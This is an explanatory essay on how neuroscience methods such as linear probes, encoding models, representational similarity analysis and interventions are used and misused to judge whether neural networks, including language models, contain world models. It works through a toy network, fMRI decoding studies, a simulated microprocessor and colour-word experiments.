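# Neuroscience methods for judging whether neural networks hold accurate world models

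## What the methods measure and what counts as a world model

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They include language models, which predict the next word of a text, and many of the programs that play board games or steer robots. Some of these networks receive only text or lists of moves, never a map or a picture of the board. Researchers have nevertheless reported finding maps and boards, which they call "world models", encoded in the numbers that the networks compute between input and output.

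Neuroscientists have long used the methods behind these reports to study what recorded activity in part of a brain represents. The methods fall into three main families. A decoding model predicts the state of the world from the recorded activity, while an encoding model predicts the activity from the state of the world. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of items as similar. People who study artificial networks call a decoding model a "probe". They use probes routinely and encoding models much less often, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe in a survey of tools for studying brains and artificial networks.

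### Layers, activations and world states

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, describe the typical unit of a neural network as taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Units sit in layers, and each layer passes its output to later ones. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which brings the network's output a little closer to the desired one.

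For each input, a layer produces one number per unit. This list of numbers is the layer's activation vector, or its activations. The world state is the true situation behind the input. For a network given only a list of Othello moves, the world state is the arrangement of discs on the board that those moves produce.

The methods are easier to judge on a network small enough to check by hand. Its world is a dial with four positions, so the state s is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and its task is to report the position. The network receives s as input and has one hidden layer of two units, with activations h₁ = s and h₂ = 2s. The output is h₁, so h₂ has no effect on it. With the dial at 3, the activations are (3, 6) and the output is 3.

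### Definitions of a world model

"World model" has no agreed definition, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. This is partly because separate research communities adopted the phrase. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated video looks, while a reinforcement learning (training by reward) researcher judges it by whether it improves task performance.

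Mitchell uses a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest level is a look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their later positions. The highest level is a simulator that includes gravity, which also covers situations that never occurred, such as Earth orbiting a heavier Sun.

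Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set their definition at the level of the map. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image (call this step α), and the network turns the image into motor commands. Cut the network at some layer, so that f₁ is the computation from image to activations and f₂ is the computation from activations to commands. The candidate world model M is the robot's place on a floor plan. A function φ assigns each real situation its place on the plan, and a function g reads a place on the plan from the activations. The layer contains the world model if, for every situation w,

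φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the right-hand side, we photograph the room, run the network on the photograph up to the chosen layer, and read off the position. The definition requires this position to be the same point on the plan that we would get by looking at the room directly. In practice the match will be approximate, and a partial match is evidence for a world model that explains only part of what the network does.

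Without limits on φ and g, the condition would be trivial to satisfy, because a complicated enough g could do all the computation itself. The researcher must therefore restrict both functions to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function, which is a weighted sum of its inputs.

Even then, some trivial cases qualify, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. One is that the world model be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function extracts it from the raw input. This condition is hard to satisfy because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography and social structure. Finding such structure inside a language model therefore does not establish that the network's computation produced it. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, for many systems that change over time, a window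 of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity is enough to reconstruct all n dimensions of the system. The input data may thus already contain all the information needed to reconstruct the system.

A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function extracts it from the output. A network that labels reviews as positive or negative must carry information about sentiment, so finding it there is uninteresting. A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. The standard example is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The unit's activation tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed the activation at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. This world model is causal but not complete,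 because the unit does not determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models, which hold only for some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems will contain local ones at best.

The dial network meets the basic definition, since a weighted sum of its activations returns s. It is neither learned nor emergent, because s is both its input and its output. This makes the network useful for evaluating methods, since a method that gives it a perfect score does not test for either condition.

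A world model here is an internal representation of the world state that the network uses to produce its outputs. The requirement that the network use the representation matters most when the question is how the network works. Correct behaviour is not part of the definition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

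Many researchers ask for more. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, whereas *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) puts them into the definition. There a world model needs a state S and also dynamics, a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action A:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ)

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of networks trained on games of chance, uses a similar definition, in which the internal state must evolve roughly as the hidden state of the world does. This requires a network to represent how the world changes as well as its current state. Suppose the dial moves forward one position every second and returns from 3 to 0. The activations (s, 2s) are the same whether or not the network encodes any part of that rule, so no analysis of single states can detect it. A world model is faithful when it agrees with the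 real states and rules, including in situations unlike the training data.

### Probes, encoding models and RSA

A linear probe predicts the state as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant:

ŝ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on a set of examples, usually with a slight penalty on large weights. If the state is a category, such as black, white or empty for a square on a board, the probe computes one sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.

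The probe tests only whether weighted sums of these activations can recover the state. It is limited to weighted sums because a single neuron further along could compute one, so success suggests that the next stage of processing could pick up the information in one step, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018). They also stress that the choice of test examples matters. A decoder could tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog even with signals from the retina, where any two different images produce different activity. To support a claim about cats and dogs, it has to succeed on animals that were not in its training set. Similarly, a probe for the state of a board game has to be tested on new positions.

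In the dial network, any probe whose weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 returns s exactly. The weights (1, 0) use only h₁, (0, 1/2) use only h₂, and (3, −1) use both. The penalty on large weights favours the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (1/5, 2/5). The probe's reading is then s/5 + 4s/5, so four fifths of it comes from h₂, the unit that has no effect on the network's output. The weights reflect what best meets the probe's training objective, which need not match what each unit encodes or does.

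An encoding model predicts each unit's activation from features of the world. With a single feature s, the prediction for unit j is

ĥⱼ = aⱼs + cⱼ

and the usual score is the share of variance explained, computed on inputs that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ(hⱼ − ĥⱼ)² / Σ(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)²

Here h̄ⱼ is the unit's average activation. A score of 1 means that the features explain all of the unit's variation, and 0 means that they do no better than the average. Both units in the dial network score 1, and they would also score 1 if the experimenter had used the feature 3 − s, which is the dial read backwards. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the network represents the chosen features rather than others that fit equally well. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the mistake of inferring that it does the "feature fallacy".

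RSA needs no fitted link between units and features. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, break the method into steps. The experimenter first measures how far apart the activations are for every pair of items and collects the distances in a dissimilarity matrix. A second matrix holds the distances that a model predicts, and a comparison measure, often a correlation coefficient, scores the agreement between the two. When several models compete, a statistical test then decides whether one predicts the distances better than another. For the activations and the world state, the matrices and the score are

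D_net(i, j) = ‖h(i) − h(j)‖  and  D_world(i, j) = |s(i) − s(j)|

ρ = correlation between the ranks of D_net and the ranks of D_world, over all pairs i < j

The score depends only on how the pairs rank by distance, so the units of measurement don't affect it. The four dial positions form six pairs. Their distances in the network are √5 times their distances on the dial, so the ranks agree completely and ρ = 1. RSA tests whether the network and the world have the same pattern of similarities. They can have the same pattern for uninteresting reasons, for instance because both follow some third property of the items.

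All the methods score perfectly on this network, which hides how much they differ. If we add a third unit whose activation is 0 when s is even and 10 when s is odd, the same probe still returns s without error by giving the new unit a weight of zero. The encoding model, however, explains only 20 per cent of the new unit's variance. The unit's large swings also dominate the distances, so positions 0 and 2 are now closer together than positions 0 and 1, and the rank correlation drops from 1 to exactly 0. A probe can find one piece of information among any amount of other activity, while encoding models and RSA measure how much of the activity the world state accounts for. The same layer can therefore have a high probe score and a low RSA score.

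### Controls for what a probe would find anyway

A perfect probe score may owe more to the probe than to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. They built a meaningless twin of this task. Each word in the vocabulary received one tag at random and kept it in every sentence. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

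selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The network under study was ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task. The control shows that the largest one could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words, and that even the linear probe memorised a good deal. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had much higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer may simply make it easier to identify individual words.

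The same test can be applied to the dial by giving positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 the random labels 2, 0, 3 and 1. The best straight line through these labels is flat, so a linear probe explains none of their variance, while it explains all the variance of the true positions. A look-up table with four entries gets both tasks right and so has no selectivity. The linear probe passes the control perfectly even though the network does not use h₂. Selectivity therefore helps show whether a probe has just memorised its labels, but not whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

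*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because they give each word a single tag throughout, while in real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It adds that the ideal solver of a control task would be a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. Ranking the probes by selectivity would have made it the least trustworthy in the study, but the study's other tests pointed the other way, so selectivity is better used as a warning sign than to rank probes.

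A control also has to be designed for the shortcut that the probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether activations copied from a given step of a language model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Early steps succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a step came. One of the controls therefore shuffled the true labels among steps at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the average advantage was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, 0.284, in LLaMA 3.1 8B. In a board game, the corresponding shortcut might be the number of moves played so far.

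A different kind of control uses an untrained network. The experimenter gives a network of the same design random weights and trains a fresh probe on it. If that probe does as well, the information did not come from training. For example, random weights might give the dial network the activations 0.3s and −1.7s. A linear probe, an encoding model and RSA would all return perfect scores again, because the input was already s. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison as a test of their "learned" condition.

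*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tested small networks trained on sequences from a process whose hidden states the experimenters knew. When those states were easy to infer from the visible sequence, activations from trained networks predicted the transitions between states better than activations from untrained copies did, in every training run. When the states were harder to infer, activations from the trained networks predicted the transitions only as well as those from the untrained copies.

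A researcher can also train the same probe on the network's input. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compares probes on the inner layers of a robot-control model with probes on its embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts its input. If the probes do better on the inner layers, the model's computation has made the information easier to read. The paper presents this comparison as a way to establish a causal link between the model's computations and a world model. This claim is too strong, because the comparison does not show whether the robot's actions depend on that information.

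### Present, usable and used

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things people mean when they say that a brain or a network represents something. In the weakest sense, the information is present, meaning that the activity depends statistically on the state of the world. By this standard the retina represents which object a person is looking at, although identifying the object takes much more processing. Information is usable when it bears on the system's goals or comes in a format from which a plausible reader could extract it, and ideally both. It is used when it causally affects what happens downstream.

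Linear decoding and RSA belong to the middle category. So do most existing tools for comparing representations between systems, which Baker and colleagues regard as a possible blind spot of neuroscience. Evidence of use comes mainly from interventions, in which researchers deliberately change the activity and observe the output. An informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a 2024 conference hints at how researchers mix up the categories. Some said they think of representations as used but publish evidence of usability, and nobody reported the reverse. Baker and colleagues do not rank the categories, since each suits different research. But evidence of usability is not enough for claims about world models in the causal sense, and experiments on brains have found decodable information that had no causal effect.

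In the dial network, h₂ carries usable information that the network does not use. Only the right intervention shows this. One example uses the smallest-norm probe with the dial at position 1, where the activations are (1, 2).

| Change to the activations | h₁, h₂ | Probe reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete h₂ | 1, 0 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Move along the probe direction | 3, 6 | 3 | 3 |
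| Raise h₂ alone | 1, 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Move at right angles to the probe direction | 3, 1 | 1 | 3 |

Deleting h₂ removes most of the probe's reading but does not change the output. Moving along the probe direction means adding a multiple of the weights (1/5, 2/5) to the activations, here ten times those weights. This type of edit is common in work on artificial networks, and here it succeeds completely, producing the activations that position 3 would produce and changing the output to 3. The edit proves that the network uses something the probe reads, but not that it uses every unit the probe reads, because the whole effect passes through h₁. Raising h₂ alone changes the reading by the same amount without changing the output. In the last row of the table, the output changes but the probe's reading does not.

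These edits differ in whether they stay within the set of activations that real inputs produce. For every real dial position, the probe's reading and the output agree, so no experiment within that set can distinguish the probe (1/5, 2/5) from the probe (1, 0), which reads only the unit that matters. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the causal condition outside the set. However, a large network's responses to activations it never normally produces may reveal little about its ordinary operation.

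A network can also be inaccurate even if changing its activations changes its output. Suppose the output were 3 − h₁. The activations would be unchanged, so all three methods would still give perfect scores, and changing h₁ would still change the output, but the network would give the wrong position every time. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in humans, in which a person wearing prism glasses, which shift or flip the image, has nearly all the visual information needed to grasp a cup but still reaches to the wrong side. An intervention therefore has to change the output in the way the altered state implies.

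The rules by which states change also need separate evidence. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) uses a test world with 121 states, the points of an 11-by-11 grid that wraps around at the edges, and ten reversible actions, such as shifting a point or swapping its coordinates. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, receive a starting point and up to six actions and predict the end point. The evaluation adds sequences of seven to twelve actions and different routes that end at the same place. Decoding the state from the network's activations is evidence only that the information is available. If an edit to the activations moves the output to the intended state, and does so better than edits aimed at wrong states, this shows that the output can use that information. Neither result shows that an action, applied inside the network, carries the activations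 for one state to the activations for the next. The strongest claim requires evidence of both use and correct transitions, in a network that also performs the task.

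## Visual cortex, a microprocessor and a counting network

We can see from the dial network's wiring that h₂ has no effect on the output. Nobody has a comparable wiring diagram of human visual cortex, so brain-imaging researchers need another way to tell whether the brain uses the information a decoder finds. One option is to compare that information with the answers people give.

### Shape information in visual cortex

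Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The measurements from all the voxels in a region form a pattern, which plays the same role as an activation vector. If patterns for the same kind of object resemble each other more than patterns for different kinds do, the region contains information about the kind of object.

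Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people judging the shapes of objects. They compared retinotopic cortex, the visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field, with the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area that responds to objects. They reasoned that if the brain uses a pattern to choose an answer, the pattern should be stronger when the answer is right.

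The LOC and retinotopic cortex both contained information about the object's category, but the pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the LOC. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) note in *Decoding the Brain* that the category could be decoded from the LOC on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. This makes it less likely that people weren't looking when they made mistakes, since that should have weakened the patterns in both areas. The result suggests that behaviour depends on the pattern in the LOC, but the experiment only shows that the two are correlated.

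The link also varies within the LOC. Williams and colleagues found it in the rear part but not further forward. A 2008 follow-up, *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, compared patterns with how similar the shapes looked to people and found the opposite. Its shapes differed only subtly, whereas Williams and colleagues used very distinct ones, so the part of the LOC that tracks behaviour may depend on the task.

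### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues argue that many neuroscientists rely on what they call the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. The argument for it is that a pattern can represent something only if later stages of the brain can extract it, and a neuron could compute the same weighted sum as a linear decoder, so whatever the decoder extracts should also be available to the brain.

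Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A linear decoder will use any difference between the conditions that improves its performance, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns about 2 mm wide. A typical voxel is more than 2 mm across, too coarse to resolve the columns, yet decoders can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI. The voxels may sample the columns unevenly, or the decoder may use a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field or responses to the edges of the pattern. The decoder would succeed under any of these explanations. V1 does represent orientation, but the evidence for this comes from other research.

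Better decoding does not solve the problem, because a decoder's accuracy need not reflect how strongly a brain area represents something. In one fMRI experiment, a decoder identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Decoders can also miss information that is present. fMRI decoders could not recover face identity from certain areas of the macaque brain, although recordings from single neurons show that those areas represent it strongly.

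Shared noise is another reason why a decoder's weights can mislead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels that share the same noise, only one of which responds to the stimulus. Writing s for the stimulus and n for the noise, a simple version is

v₁ = s + n,  v₂ = n,  v₁ − v₂ = s

The best decoder subtracts the second voxel from the first. It gives both voxels weights of equal size, even though the second on its own contains no information about the stimulus.

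Ritchie and colleagues think a link to behaviour, like the one in the LOC, helps to support the dictum but is not enough. For example, activity in V1 predicts whether a person sees a certain visual illusion, but this may only be because V1 influences the later areas that determine what the person reports. They ask for a psychological model that connects the arrangement of the patterns to details of behaviour. In two studies of this kind, people categorised an object faster when its pattern lay further from the decoder's boundary between the categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider these studies sufficient either, but see them as the way forward.

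Even a detailed match of this kind would be a correlation. If the dial network took longer to report some positions than others, even h₂, which the network doesn't use, would predict its response times. Evidence that a system uses a representation requires an intervention, which in a brain means stimulating or silencing neurons and observing what the person or animal does.

Decoding is still useful before such an experiment. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that finding particular information in a region supports some theories of the region and counts against others. The finding therefore gives the experimenter a specific hypothesis about what stimulation should change.

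### A microprocessor that engineers understand

Neuroscience methods are hard to check on the brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A virtually identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording used this reconstruction to simulate every transistor while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as equivalent to a nerve impulse.

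| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Plot each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown are not directly related to pixel brightness |
| Correlate the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group | The interactions behind this are very simple |
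| Average the activity within a region | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers, small stores for numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results; in Pitfall there is no influence in return | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduce the activity of all transistors to six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip computes |

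They also disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Disabling any of the remaining 45 per cent made no difference.

Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If only Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor, that transistor is presumably part of an operation that the other two games did not require while starting up, and a fourth game might well require it. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about the chip might instead conclude that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

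The lesions were interventions with causal effects, but they misled because a crash shows that a part is necessary without showing what it contributes. A more informative intervention would replace the number in a register with another number and check whether the chip computes with the new one. Claims that a network uses a world model have to pass the same kind of test.

The tuning curves fail for a different reason. They are simple encoding models with brightness as their only feature. Jonas and Kording think the apparent tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game, which would affect both screen brightness and the activity of many transistors.

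Jonas and Kording raise most of the objections to the analogy between a brain and a microprocessor. Neurons are analog and noisy, and a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. When one brain region is damaged, others can take over. Evolution shaped the brain, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. The chip has a single type of component, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment.

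I would add...

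## Colour words and the comparison of similarity structures

The microprocessor's transistors seemed "tuned" to brightness, probably because brightness and transistor activity both changed with the stage of the game. Comparisons of similarity structures can mislead in the same way. Colour is a good example because psychologists have measured how different colours look to people, while a language model trained only on text receives no images. If its activations for "red" are closer to those for "orange" than to those for "blue", the way people write about colours must carry some information about how colours look.

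### Colour words in early language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models that newer systems have since replaced. They started from a study in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour chips, and kept the 18 most common of the 122 words these speakers used. They gave each word the average position of the chips it had been used to name, so "red" was at the average position of the chips that speakers had called red. The positions were in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look.

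To obtain activations, they put each word into 366 sentences, which combined three templates, such as "the skirt is red", with 122 objects that come in many colours. They averaged the activations over the sentences, separately for each layer. The similarity of two words was the correlation between their activation vectors. For two colours at a distance d in CIELAB, the similarity was

similarity = exp(−0.001 d²)

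This gives 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.08 at a distance of 50 and practically 0 at a distance of 100, so all pairs of colours beyond a certain distance count as equally different. The score was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Across all comparisons such as "is this pair more similar than that pair?", it is the share on which the two tables agree minus the share on which they disagree.

BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's scored 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means the two tables agree on about 62 of every 100 comparisons, compared with 50 by chance. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours among the words, the scores were no longer significant. Scores also tended to rise with model size, from 0.08 for the smallest BERT to 0.24 for the largest.

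Simpler methods did almost as well. fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. Plain statistics on the words within three places of each colour word scored 0.17. Choosing the best of many layers favours BERT, whose average over all layers was 0.19, below fastText's score. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space markedly better than simple statistics do. Their linear probes give this some support, with a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for fastText. The RSA scores hardly support it, and they don't show that BERT's computation added anything to the information in word co-occurrence.

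The match was also coarse, mostly reflecting broad families of colours. Both BERT and CIELAB placed violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive, black and grey, but the order of similarities within such groups did not consistently match.

### Larger models and harder descriptions

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, replaced the 18 common words with almost a million colour names that users had invented on a website. The match with colour space was low, and it fell further as the names became more subjective. It also depended heavily on which names were compared. Among the yellows, names related to the sun had an alignment score of 0.81 and names related to taxis 0.53. Pooling both groups with names related to bananas gave a score of 0.45. Yet the models were surprisingly good at choosing the right comparison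 between two names, such as "darker" or "lighter", so a low alignment score did not mean that a model could not compare the colours.

Three years later, the same researchers studied larger models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026). They tested text-only versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with two to nine billion parameters, all well below the current frontier. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which like RSA compares two tables of pairwise similarities, though its values are not on the same scale as τ. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the alignment with CIELAB peaked between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on the model, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer.

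In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the peak was at layer 0, the list of word vectors that the model looks up before its layers compute anything. So the bigger models raise the same doubt as BERT did. Much of the colour structure is already in the word vectors, and later layers reorganise the activations around other things.

Descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", aligned three to four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms evoke standard colour categories. But they averaged the activations over all the words in a description, so shared words may explain part of the difference. "Bright red" and "dark red" would get similar vectors because both contain "red", even in a system with no information about how red looks.

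Probes could be accurate even when alignment was weak. A linear probe on Mistral's sixth layer separated warm from cool colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The dial network with a third unit also combined weak alignment with accurate probes. Loyola and colleagues argue that better alignment predicts better probe accuracy, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they computed were significant.

Some later results look more favourable. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) matched the colour similarities that GPT-4 reported to those of people with typical colour vision, and found very good agreement. The comparison used only the model's answers, so it leaves open whether GPT-4's internal representations are similar too. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) examined the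 activations of models that also receive images. The activations for 100 hues formed a closed loop, as on a colour wheel, but the hues that English speakers call green were bunched together.

### Equal scores from different computations

Shared words are an example of a general problem, which four vegetables and fruits are enough to demonstrate. Suppose one system registers only colour (A), with 0 for red and 1 for green. Another registers only shape (B), with 0 for round and 1 for long. We first show them a cherry, a tomato, a cucumber and a green bean. Colour takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and so does shape. We then show them a tomato, a red chilli, a pea and a cucumber. Colour is still 0, 0, 1, 1, but shape is now 0, 1, 0, 1. The distances for the six pairs are:

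| Items compared | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, both sets | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape, cherry set | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape, chilli set | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the cherry set, the distance tables of the two systems correlate at 1, although the systems have nothing in common. With the chilli set, the correlation is −0.5. It is negative because no two items share both colour and shape, so every pair that is close for one system is far apart for the other. With two items of each kind, the correlation would be −0.17, and with many it would approach 0. Only the choice of items changes the score.

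In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the false match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the chosen items a "modulation effect". Their first example has two systems that compare points on a plane, one by the distance between them and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. For clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems' similarity tables are highly correlated, because the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. For clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation is low, because the clusters are far apart but lie in the same direction.

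Dujmović and colleagues then produced the same effects in image-recognition networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained others on photographs with one added pixel, whose location indicated the category. These networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed close to chance when it was absent, so they had learned to find the pixel and nothing about animals or vehicles. In one version, the pixel locations were close together for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between a network trained this way and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel locations did not follow the ordinary network's similarities.

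The trick also worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late visual area that responds to objects. The researchers placed a small patch in each image at a location based on the similarities between these recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Because they had deliberately arranged these coincidences, Dujmović and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they placed the pixels without using the brain data. They followed only the obvious hierarchy of the categories, with the pixels for animate things near each other, those for faces near each other, and so on. The resulting networks matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Real categories have this kind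 of hierarchy in many respects at once. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so systems that rely on different features could easily produce similar tables. The experiments make false matches plausible but, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, do not show that any published match is false.

Some philosophers would reply that a representation consists only of its similarity relations, so two systems with the same relations represent the same thing. If so, the colour system and the shape system have the same representation when we show them cherries and different ones when we show them chillies. That view is of little use for judging world models, because there we want to know which features of the world the network has captured.

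### Important features that barely affect the distances

RSA can also miss something that a network does compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to report two independent features of each list:

easy = A  and  hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

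The easy feature is the value of one entry. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other entries are 1, so changing any one of the four changes the answer. The network learned to report both without error on new lists. But according to a later discussion in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations in the layer just before the output, while the hard feature explained only about 5 per cent.

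The network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with a feature present and absent, then edited the network's activations by adding or subtracting multiples of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test list without changing its answer about the other, unless the edit to the hard feature was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller edit than flipping the answer about the easy one.

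They trace the imbalance to two causes. Networks learn the easy feature first, and features learned earlier take up more of the activity. Networks can also build the hard feature from simpler steps in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern. The imbalance is common but not universal. For example, one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster.

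The vegetable example shows how this affects RSA. Suppose a network represents both colour and shape, in separate directions, but colour accounts for ten times as much variance. In the chilli set, two items are then at distance 1 if they differ only in shape, √10 (about 3.16) if they differ only in colour, and √11 (about 3.32) if they differ in both. With an ordinary correlation, the network's distances score 0.998 against colour and −0.45 against shape. A network that did not represent shape would score 1 and −0.5. A rank correlation would distinguish the two networks more clearly, giving 0.87 and 0 for the one that represents both features, because ranks don't depend on how far 3.32 exceeds 3.16. In a real network, other activity would easily blur such a small gap.

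Lampinen and colleagues found this distortion in trained networks. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Networks trained only on hard tasks could look less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easy ones. RSA would therefore not correctly rank networks by how similar their computations are.

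This matters for world models because the rules of a world often resemble the hard feature. In chess, a player may castle only if the king and the rook involved have not yet moved. Whether they have moved can determine which moves are legal, but might barely affect the distances between positions. An experimenter could look for this feature by comparing positions that differ only in the right to castle, but would have to think of the rule first. Interventions do not remove the difficulty because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually choose what to edit using methods that favour strong signals. They may therefore confirm that one feature is used and overlook another.

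### How to make a similarity comparison convincing

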